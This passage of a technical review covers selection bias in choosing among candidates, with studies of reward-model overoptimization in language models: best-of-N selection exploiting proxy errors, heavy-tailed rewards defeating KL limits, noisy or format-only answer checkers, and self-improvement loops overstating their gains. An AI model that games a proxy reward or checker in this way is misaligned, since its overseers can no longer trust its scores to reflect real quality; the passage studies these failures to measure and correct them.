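For decisions over many steps, Chen and colleagues prove a bound whose main terms involve the number of states and the coverage ratio, which measures how well the records match the best policy. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, so if the records follow the best policy exactly, a thousand other available actions add nothing to it. But if the old system chose evenly among 100 actions, the ratio is at least 100, and the data requirement rises in proportion to the ratio. Having more actions can therefore still increase the data requirement, because the records cover the best policy less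 well.

Other researchers had concluded that pessimism is optimal for a wide range of data sets, which seems to contradict the near-tie between the rules. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain that those researchers fixed the coverage ratio before looking for the worst case, while Xiao and colleagues let the worst case include data that barely cover the best candidate. They add that a pessimistic rule competes well with the policy that collected the data, which matters to a firm that mainly wants to avoid doing worse than it does now.

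### The Bayesian objection

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that penalising uncertainty can raise regret. They treat the data as fixed and describe the uncertain true values with a posterior distribution. They measure regret by the smallest number it will stay below with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%.

Their counterexample has one candidate whose value is known exactly and many uncertain candidates with higher average values. Suppose the safe candidate is worth exactly 0, and 100 others have independent posteriors with mean 3.8 and standard deviation 1. The union-bound penalty for 100 candidates at delta = 0.05 is 3.90, so each uncertain candidate gets a lower bound of −0.10 and the pessimist takes the safe one, even though each of the others has a better than 99.99% chance of being worth more. On average,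 the pessimist gives up 3.8 compared with someone who picks any one of the uncertain candidates. With 95% probability, the pessimist's regret is below 7.1, compared with 4.3 for the other person.

One problem is that subtracting a penalty from a posterior mean corrects twice for the errors that made the chosen option look good, because a posterior mean from a correct prior already accounts for them.

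A little caution does reduce this kind of regret. In the example, the safe candidate is the better choice if the others' posterior mean is below about 1.0. With a million uncertain candidates, that threshold rises only to about 1.2, while the union-bound penalty rises from 3.9 to 5.8. A wider search increases expected regret, since the best of a million candidates is probably far better than whichever one the analyst picks, but it hardly changes how much uncertainty should count against a candidate.

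Petrik and colleagues propose BRMOB, a method that directly minimizes an upper bound on the regret and may divide the choice among several candidates. Suppose two candidates have independent posteriors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking one gives a regret below 2.33 with 95% probability. Assigning half of the customers to each lowers that figure to 1.39, although the average regret is 0.56 either way. A firm that can divide its customers gets this benefit, but tossing a coin in a one-off decision does not provide it, because only one candidate is chosen.

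Petrik and colleagues tested BRMOB on simulated problems with up to 100 candidates and a correct prior. Both BRMOB and choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean clearly beat FlatOPO, an existing pessimistic method, on regret. The comparison favors both alternatives because FlatOPO's penalty grows with the square root of the number of unknown parameters instead of a logarithm. With 50 parameters and a failure rate of 10%, it deducts 24 posterior standard deviations. They also tried smaller penalties and report that none did better than choosing the highest posterior mean. The tests don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

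### Why the two results are compatible

Xiao and colleagues hold the true values fixed and ask how a rule performs over repeated data sets, including those from the least favourable true values. Petrik and colleagues hold the data fixed and average over the true values that a prior considers plausible. Their later theorem is compatible with the earlier ones, because when rules tie in the worst case, the analyst needs something else, such as a prior, to choose between them. Petrik and colleagues also agree that a lower bound is the right tool when the analyst wants a value that the choice will reach with high probability.

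| Aim | Rule | Effect of N on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value, with a trusted prior | Highest posterior mean | None, unless the scores also inform the prior |
| A value reached with 95% posterior probability | Highest posterior mean minus 1.645 posterior standard deviations | None, with the same exception |
| Low regret with 95% posterior probability | BRMOB | Small in the example above |
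| Lowest worst-case regret, without a prior | Pessimist, optimist and raw estimate all come close | No rule is clearly better |
| Low regret whenever the best candidate is well measured | Highest estimate minus the union-bound penalty | Counts more against candidates with little data |

If candidates A and B come from a pool known to vary widely, B is the choice for the first three aims. Under a flat prior, it has a 99.8% chance of being the better of the two. After a wide search, A is the choice for the last aim. An analyst who disagrees with that choice is disputing the aim or the prior, which more mathematics won't settle.

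### Matching the correction to the aim

*Valuing Winners* applies a similar argument to randomized experiments. Besides the overstatement and the regret, it considers how far the winner's score exceeds the best treatment's true value, which equals the overstatement minus the regret.

Bootstrap corrections subtract an estimated bias after the choice, so they can't change the regret. Sample splitting can change it, because it uses only some of the data to choose. Suppose two treatments differ by half a standard deviation and each has 50 participants. Choosing with all the data picks the worse treatment 0.6% of the time. Choosing with half the data picks it 3.8% of the time, so the average regret is about six times as large.

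The paper simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each case 20,000 times. Its recommendations vary with the aim and with the size of the true difference, in standard deviations:

| Aim | No difference | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased forecast of the winner | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Raw score |
| Unbiased estimate of the best treatment's value | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction | Raw score |
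| Accurate 95% interval | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or the hybrid method | Ordinary interval |
| Low regret | Any | Raw score | Raw score |

An empirical likelihood interval contains the possible true values that some modest reweighting of the observed data could support. *Valuing Winners* proposes its own version, which first tests whether the treatments are close to a tie and then sets the interval's width accordingly.

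A second simulation imitated an online testing platform, with 5,700 visitors, two to ten versions of a page and no true effect for 82% of them. Choosing by raw score again gave the lowest regret for every number of versions. These experiments gave each treatment the same number of participants, so most corrections were unlikely to change the winner. The result confirms the equal-penalty argument but is weak evidence about A and B, where one candidate has 16 times as much data as the other.

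*Valuing Winners* also warns that a correction can add so much noise that a manager no longer has grounds to adopt a winner that really is better. For example, a lead of two standard errors over the current version becomes only 1.4 standard errors when the estimate uses half the data.

### What would settle a particular case

An analyst can check how much breadth matters by comparing the penalties at a low and a high N. If the noise has standard deviation 1, and one candidate has 100 observations and another has 80, their penalties differ by 0.04 at N = 10 and by 0.07 at N = 1,000,000. Breadth changes the choice only if the candidate with less data leads by between 0.04 and 0.07. With 400 and 25 observations, that range is much wider, from 0.49 to 0.87.

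If the data are uneven, the analyst still needs to know whether a good candidate is among those with plenty of data. The scores alone can't settle this, but knowing how the data were collected may help. Pessimism is more likely to work if the records come from experts who mostly chose well than if they mostly cover discarded options. The analyst can also pick some neglected candidates at random and measure them properly. If none of 20 beats A, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the neglected candidates do. That is some reassurance about pessimism, but in a pool of a million, more than 100,000 better candidates could remain.

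It also matters whether the choice is final. Sentenac and colleagues show that pessimism works better over a short period of use and optimism over a long one, because an optimist's early mistakes produce data that improve later choices. Their algorithm moves from pessimism to optimism and performs nearly as well as the better of the two at any point. Suppose a firm will serve 1,000 customers and tries B on the first 100. The trial loses about 30 units compared with A if B is worth nothing, but switching to B for good gains 600 if B is worth 0.90.

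When further measurement is possible, taking another 375 observations of B resolves most of the dispute. Both candidates then have 400 observations and the same penalty, so N no longer affects which ranks higher. B's lucky start also matters much less. If B is really worth 0.20, its first 25 observations overstated it by 0.70, but its estimate from all 400 is too high by only 0.04 on average.

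## How errors behave among the highest scores

Most of the penalties compared so far grow like √(log N). This rate is correct only if large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution and every candidate's error has the same typical size. Violations of either assumption matter more in a wide search than in a narrow one, because a wide search selects its winner from among the candidates with the rarest errors.

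### How fast the largest error grows

The tail of an error distribution describes how likely errors above a high level x are. Among N independent errors, the largest is usually close to the level that a single error exceeds with probability 1/N. Solving for that level gives the growth rate for each kind of tail:

- The chance that a normal error with standard deviation e exceeds x shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2e²), so the largest error grows like e√(2 log N).
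- With an exponential tail, the chance shrinks like exp(−x/b) for some scale b, so the largest error grows like b log N.
- With a power-law tail, the chance shrinks like 1/x^α, so the largest error grows like N^(1/α).

The table gives the average largest error for distributions with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The Gumbel distribution represents the exponential case because its upper tail is exponential and the largest of N Gumbel errors averages exactly b log N, where b is 0.78. The power law has α = 3.

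| N | Normal | Gumbel | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 155 |

The three distributions are hard to tell apart with ten candidates but differ enormously with a million. An analyst who studies the errors of a few dozen candidates therefore learns little about the errors that will determine the result of a wide search.

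The union bound still works with heavy tails if the analyst sets each penalty at the level that a single error exceeds with probability delta/N. For ten candidates and delta = 0.05, the penalty is 2.6 standard deviations for normal errors, 3.7 for Gumbel errors and 5.0 for the power law. For a million candidates, the penalties are 5.3, 12.7 and about 310. An analyst who wrongly assumes normal errors and deducts the usual 5.8 standard deviations from each of a million estimates will see about 330 bounds fail if the errors are Gumbel, and about 3,600 if they follow the power law.

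Normal tails are a reasonable assumption when each estimate averages many independent observations, such as the results on a 1,000-question test. A reward model instead scores each answer with a single pass through one network. Its errors come from its training, and no theorem guarantees that their tails are normal.

### What the winner is worth

The tail also determines whether a wider search finds better candidates. Suppose that true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the errors are independent of them but can have any distribution. Let f be the density of the scores. Repeating the derivation of Tweedie's formula, with the roles of true value and error swapped, gives

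average true value at score x = m − s² × (slope of log f at x).

If the candidates are independent, the formula also applies to the winner, for the reason Dawid gave. The winning score rises with N, so when N is large, the winner's value depends on the slope of log f at very high scores.

If the errors are normal, log f has slope −(x − m)/(s² + e²), which steepens as x rises, so the winner's average true value keeps rising with its score, as in the earlier pool. If the errors have an exponential tail, the slope settles at −1/b, so the winner's average true value levels off at m + s²/b. If they follow a power law, the slope is about −(α + 1)/x, which approaches zero, so the winner's average true value falls back to m and a very high score is almost entirely error.

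The next table shows the winner's average true value in a pool with m = 0 and s = e = 1, for the same three error distributions.

| N | Normal errors | Gumbel errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.03 |

With Gumbel errors, the winner of a million candidates scores 11.4 on average but is worth no more than the winner of 10,000. With power-law errors, the winner of ten candidates is worth much more than the winner of a million. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't fix this, because the same candidate stays on top. The analyst has to search less widely or measure the leading candidates again.

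*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) proves the Gumbel result for best-of-N. If an error is Gumbel with scale b, then exp(−error/b) is exponentially distributed, like a random waiting time. For a candidate with true value v, exp(−score/b) is therefore a waiting time with rate exp(v/b). The highest score corresponds to the shortest wait, so each candidate's chance of winning is its share of the total rate. Reweighting a normal pool of true values with standard deviation s by exp(v/b) raises its mean by exactly s²/b. In Li's simulation with s = 1, the best-scoring of 16,384 candidates had an average true value of 1.00 when b was 1 and 1.96 when b was 0.5, close to the limits of 1 and 2.

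### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses its title as the name for the case where the winner's value falls back to the average. Its theorem doesn't require normal true values. The errors must be independent of the true values and subexponential, which means that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The true values must have a finite mean, and for large x, the probability that a true value exceeds x must be smaller than the probability that an error does, by a factor of more than x. Under these conditions, the average true value of the candidates that score above a threshold approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises.

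The proof considers three ways a candidate can score above the threshold. It can have an ordinary value and a huge error, a fairly large value and a fairly large error, or a huge value. Because the errors are subexponential, a fairly large value with a fairly large error is much rarer than a single huge error. A huge value is rarer still, because the true values have a lighter tail than the errors. Almost every candidate above the threshold therefore has an ordinary value and a huge error.

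Li notes that this theorem covers every candidate above a threshold, not the best of N. Li expects the same conclusion for best-of-N but does not prove it. For normal true values and power-law errors, the slope formula above covers best-of-N directly.

Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Gumbel errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem, which is consistent with their intermediate outcome.

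A limit on KL divergence, which developers often use to keep a trained language model close to its base model, also fails when rewards have heavy tails. Suppose the reward of the base model's outputs exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy can raise the probability of outputs that score above 10,000 to one in 1,000 and leave the rest almost unchanged. This adds about 15 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the rewards were normal with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.02 could add at most 0.17. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Such a policy may be no more useful than the base model. A quantilizer avoids the problem because it limits how much more likely each output can become, whereas the new policy in this example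 makes the top outputs a billion times as likely.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether reward models have heavy tails. They gave 30,000 sequences of random tokens to two open reward models, and gave one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal for the written passages. For the random sequences, the other model's scores also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million passages, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

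These tests measured rewards, not errors, but a light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error. If the errors were also independent of true value, optimizing such a reward should not make answers worse. Earlier experiments found that it does make them worse, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value.

If errors depend on true values, the winner's value can stop rising even when every error is normal. In one of the paper's examples, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. Candidates worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have exact scores. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre candidates, because only they can have a large positive error. The paper gives the limit of the average true value as zero, but working through the densities gives 1, because the better mediocre candidates reach high scores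 more often. With either limit, the winner's value stops rising as the search widens.

### The rise and fall of best-of-N

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimized answers against the proxies.

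For best-of-N they fitted the curve

gain in true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(KL divergence),

and KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, as before. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the peak comes at a divergence of 3, which takes about 54 samples, the whole gain is gone at a divergence of 12, which takes about 440,000. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it with N as high as 60,000, so the test was a real prediction. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. More training data for the proxy gave better true scores and less decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

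The term αd grows like √(log N), as the winner's value does when true values and errors are both normal, while the loss βd² grows like log N. In a wide enough search, the loss therefore exceeds any penalty that grows like √(log N), although the fitted curve is evidence only over the range tested.

Gao and colleagues show that independent normal errors can't make the average true score decline at high proxy scores, because with such errors it rises steadily with the proxy score. The same is approximately true if the errors are small and bounded. The decline must therefore come from errors that have heavier tails or depend on the true value. Heavy tails are the less likely explanation, based on the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

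### How much search the training data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer one. In their model, the possible answers have independent normal true values with standard deviation σ, and a data set contains M comparisons between pairs of them. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. If K is the limit on KL divergence, the gain over the base model is at most

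σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The inequality behind the PAC-Bayes bound gives the limit from K. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of the highest value among the relevant answers in the data. Aouad and colleagues also construct data sets and proxies whose gain is within a constant factor of this limit, even when the comparisons are noisy.

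With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the limit from the data is 3.9σ, and 100 times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.9σ. The recommendation is to let the KL divergence, K, grow like log(pM). For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so 1,000 relevant comparisons justify roughly 2,700 samples, and the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. The theory predicts that true scores level off, but it doesn't explain why they sometimes fall afterwards. Like the 2022 experiments, these tests used another model as the standard of truth, so they can't reveal mistakes that this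 model shares with the proxies.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Mathematics problems avoid this weakness because a computer can check their answers. Yu and colleagues gave a language model with 3 billion parameters the grade-school problems in GSM8K, drew up to N = 512 answers to each, and chose among them with a reward model. Accuracy rose with N at first and then fell. To counter the fall, they used the penalty for unusual answers introduced earlier, which subtracts a multiple λ of the small network's squared prediction error from the reward. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

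| Problems | Rule for choosing the answer | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Reward alone | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MATH-500 | Reward minus penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward alone | 17.3 | 1.7 |
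| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward minus penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K. On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of non-mathematical reasoning tasks, the reward model adds nothing useful, and the best rule doesn't use it. The small network learned what typical answers look like from GSM8K alone, so the other two sets also test how well it transfers.

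Yu and colleagues used the same penalty weight λ at every N, which they chose by testing six values on GSM8K, from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). At N = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with λ = 0.2, 80.2% with 0.6, 81.0% with 0.8 and 79.8% with 1. The paper gives its setting as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, but only 0.8 is consistent with the main result. Choosing the best of six values on the same problems used to measure the gain may have slightly inflated it.

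Their theory explains why the weight need not grow with N. They assume that true value depends linearly on a few features of an answer, and that the reward model also responds to irrelevant features. The required λ depends on how strongly the reward model responds to the irrelevant ones, and the resulting limit on regret is the same at every N. But they also assume that the features are normally distributed. True values and errors are then both normal, and ordinary best-of-N keeps improving as N grows, losing only a fixed fraction of the possible gain. The theorem shows how the penalty can help, but it doesn't reproduce the decline seen in the experiments.

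How well the penalty works depends on what it treats as unusual. When the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal representation, accuracy at N = 512 reached only 74.9% at best. Networks that predicted the representation more accurately also gave worse results, apparently because they predicted it well for unusual answers too. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, and Yu and colleagues note that for easy problems the penalty filters out badly formatted answers. Some of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

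### Random mistakes and repeated ones

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports a test of two deliberately less reliable versions of a program that checks GSM8K answers. One version reversed each verdict with a known, fixed probability. The other approved any answer in the right format. For each of 512 problems, a 1-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers, and each version chose one.

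| Checker | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% reversed | 21.1% |
| Format only | 21.3% |
| No checker, one answer at random | 20.9% |

A reversal rate of 10% removes almost half of the possible gain, although the errors are bounded and therefore as light-tailed as errors can be. With a yes-or-no checker, many answers tie for the highest score, and the search can't separate them. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a problem is right and the checker reverses a share ε of its verdicts. If the search picks at random among the approved answers, the chosen one is right with probability of about

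p(1 − ε) / (p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε)

once N is large. With p = 0.2, this is 69% at ε = 0.1 and 37% at ε = 0.3, and drawing more answers doesn't raise it.

The format-only checker makes no random errors, but it tests format rather than correctness. About 94% of the model's answers already had the right format, so the checker's approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

Hou also used the checkers as the reward for training the model. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect checker, compared with 57% for selection. Random reversals at rate ε lower the average reward for a right answer from 1 to 1 − ε and raise it for a wrong answer from 0 to ε. Right answers still earn more on average, and training averages over many answers. With the format-only checker, training kept 30% and 16% of the gain, because averaging doesn't remove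 a mistake that recurs every time. These were short runs with one small model, and the results for selection and training come from different sets of problems.

### Telling noise from systematic error

When the checker's errors vary from run to run, repeating the check shows how much of the error is noise. If 10% of verdicts are wrong at random, a majority of five independent verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time. If accuracy doesn't improve with more verdicts, the errors are systematic. A typical reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the check gives no new information. Training several reward models on separate data can reveal errors that depend on the data, but not errors that all the models share. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models reduced but didn't eliminate this kind of failure.

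Comparing the winner with a random candidate is a sharper test of whether errors depend on true values. If they don't, a better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, however heavy the errors' tails, so the winner's average true value can't be below the pool's. In the earlier pool where one candidate in 10,000 exploited a flaw in the score, the highest scorer of 10,000 was worth −5.3 on average, far below the pool's average, so the errors there must depend on true values. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's choices were right only 1.7% of the time at N = 512. If a single random answer is right more often than that, the errors there must depend on true values too.

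If the winner's true value declines as the search widens but stays above the pool's average, the errors may have heavy tails or may depend on true value. The winning scores can help distinguish these explanations. Between N = 100 and N = 10,000, the largest error grows by a factor of about 1.5 if the errors are normal, 2 if they are Gumbel and 6 if they follow the power law in the tables above. If the winner's true value falls while the winning scores grow slowly, heavy tails are unlikely and the errors probably depend on true value.

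Both comparisons need reliable labels for the winners, not just for typical candidates. With 400 labelled problems at each of the two values of N, the fall on GSM8K from 79.3% to 71.5% is about 2.6 standard errors. The labels also have to come from searches as wide as the one planned. With ten candidates, all three error distributions above give winners worth 1.0 to 1.1, so no practical number of labels from searches that narrow would show which distribution applies at a million candidates.

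## What happens when search reuses its evaluation data

Most of the corrections described so far apply to a single choice, but many systems built on language models now choose repeatedly. Such a system rewrites part of itself, often a model's task instructions, and scores each rewrite on a small set of test items. It keeps the best rewrite if that beats the current version (the incumbent), then repeats the process from whichever version it kept, usually with the same items. Accepting a rewrite only if it scores better is usually called greedy acceptance.

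Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested how well corrections designed for one choice work over many rounds. They modelled a single round, checked the model on 600 held-out items, and then compared several acceptance rules in a study with a plan fixed in advance.

### A model of one round

In each round, the loop scores N rewrites and the incumbent on the same n items. A rewrite's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's, so it depends only on the items that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. Hu and Tang split it into three parts:

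measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

The true gains are normal with mean m and standard deviation s. The shared error arises because every rewrite faces the same incumbent. If the incumbent was lucky on these items, all the measured gains come out too low. Like the error that near-copies share, this one averages zero on fresh items and leaves the ranking unchanged. The best measured gain therefore overstates the true one on average by

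M_N × e² / √(s² + e²).

This is the formula from the earlier pool, except that e now covers only the rewrites' own errors. A loop can estimate e from the items on which two rewrites disagree. In Hu and Tang's runs, these errors made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in a measured gain.

The formula describes the best rewrite before the loop decides whether to keep it, and that decision adds bias when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a single rewrite lowers true accuracy by one standard error. Its measured gain is correct on average, but the loop keeps the rewrite only when the measured gain is positive. In those cases, the measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

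A Bayesian who knows m and s would therefore require more than a positive measured gain. If the errors are independent and e is the full error of a measured gain x, the posterior mean m + r(x − m) is positive only when x exceeds −m × e²/s². In one setting, Hu and Tang estimated that rewrites after the first round had a mean true gain (m) of −9.4 points and a standard deviation (s) of 7.1. With 16 items and a standard error of 7.9 points, which is within the range they observed, a rewrite needs a measured gain above 11.7 points. With 256 items, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the threshold to 0.7.

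### Checking the model on held-out items

Hu and Tang mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the same model usually answered the items and rewrote the instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving GSM8K mathematics problems. Most loops started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." and produced four rewrites per round.

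In some runs, every rewrite was scored on the 600 held-out items, which measures its true gain with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. On TREC, at least 75% of first-round rewrites helped. After the first round, 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average true effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites changed these figures little.

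To test the model of errors, they picked each round's best rewrite using n of the held-out items and measured it on the rest. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the round's average was real. Across nine settings and values of n from 8 to 256, the model's predicted share differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. This difference fell to 0.034 when they replaced the model's normal distribution of true gains with the actual distribution, which had heavier tails.

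That test used fresh items. The next table covers ordinary greedy loops, which reuse their items, and gives the average overstatement, in points, of the gain from each accepted rewrite. The predictions use values of m and s from separate pilot runs and account for the acceptance step.

| Items | First round, observed | First round, predicted | Against a selected incumbent, observed | Against a selected incumbent, predicted for fresh items |
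|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

At 16 items, the predicted and observed first-round averages match closely, whereas without the acceptance step the model would have predicted only 6.0 points. Errors in single settings are large, though. At 16 items, the prediction for the smaller model was 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, but the observed figures were 1.9 and 12.9. Each of these comparisons rests on only four to six accepted rewrites, and Hu and Tang did this analysis after the runs had finished.

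### Lock-in

After the loop has replaced its starting instruction, it overstates accepted gains by only about half as much as the model predicts for fresh items. A likely reason is that the loop reuses its items, so the incumbent keeps its lucky score. Suppose an incumbent got 12 of 16 items right (75%) but has a true accuracy of 60%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% that doesn't share this luck will score 65% on average, so it will usually lose. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It acts as an unintended pessimism penalty, blocking many harmful rewrites and some good ones. The size of the penalty depends on how much of the incumbent's luck the rewrites share, which the model doesn't describe.

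In the runs with full held-out scoring, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the reused items fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%. But most of the late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not be real.

Drawing new items every round removes lock-in, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. On TREC with 64 items, three loops with fresh items accepted 33 rewrites, and 39% of those were harmful. Three loops that reused their items accepted 16, and 25% of those were harmful. The final true gain was 14.4 points with fresh items and 21.3 with reused ones. When most rewrites are harmful, every new set of items gives the harmful ones another chance to be accepted by luck. The evidence is weak, since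 there were only three runs of each kind and the runs with fresh items also had fewer valid rewrites per round.

Lock-in slows the growth of the overstatement but doesn't prevent it. By rounds 11 to 20 of the main study, the incumbent's score was too high by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error. With 16 items, the loops had accepted only about two rewrites per run by then.

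### Acceptance rules over whole runs

For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run, drew 600 new held-out items, and ran each rule eight times in each of four settings. The table shows the final results of the greedy loops. The gap is the final score on the selection items minus held-out accuracy.

| Setting | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items |
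|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. More items also led to better instructions on TREC, but not detectably on the other two tasks, which had little room for improvement. In an earlier exploratory batch of runs, greedy loops made the model worse on Banking77, but this did not recur. With 16 items, the loops ended 0.6 points below where they started, which is within the error, although their scores on those items rose by 12.5 points.

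Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The Bayesian gate keeps a rewrite only if its measured gain and its posterior mean are both positive, with m and s taken from a pilot run. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the items and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The third rule uses McNemar's test, a standard significance test on the items where two versions disagree. The next table gives true gains with 16 items.

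| Setting | Greedy | Bayesian gate | Select-then-confirm | McNemar's test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | −4.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rewrites accepted in 32 runs | 69 | 50 | 31 | 3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. The Bayesian gate ended 2.1 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower. The gate did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

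The same gate had done well on isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang drew 16 fresh items for every decision, greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points of true accuracy per decision and the gate gained 0.28. The gate kept a rewrite in 8% of decisions and greedy acceptance in 44%, but more than half of the rewrites the gate kept were still harmful. Hu and Tang suggest that in a whole run, lock-in may already make greedy loops cautious, so further caution mainly blocks useful rewrites. They did not test this explanation separately.

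### A guarantee for each change

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, judged strict acceptance more favourably. PACE compares one rewrite with the incumbent on the same items, ignores ties, and treats each disagreement as a bet. It starts with wealth of 1 and stakes half its current wealth on the rewrite being right, so a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the rewrite as soon as wealth reaches 20.

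If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best and the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The loop can therefore check the wealth after every item and stop early without weakening the guarantee.

PACE controls the chance of accepting any one useless rewrite, but not the chance of a false acceptance somewhere in a run, so 100 useless rewrites could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The proof also requires items that weren't used to create or choose the rewrite. Shawn's loops reuse the same 40 items, and the paper treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question.

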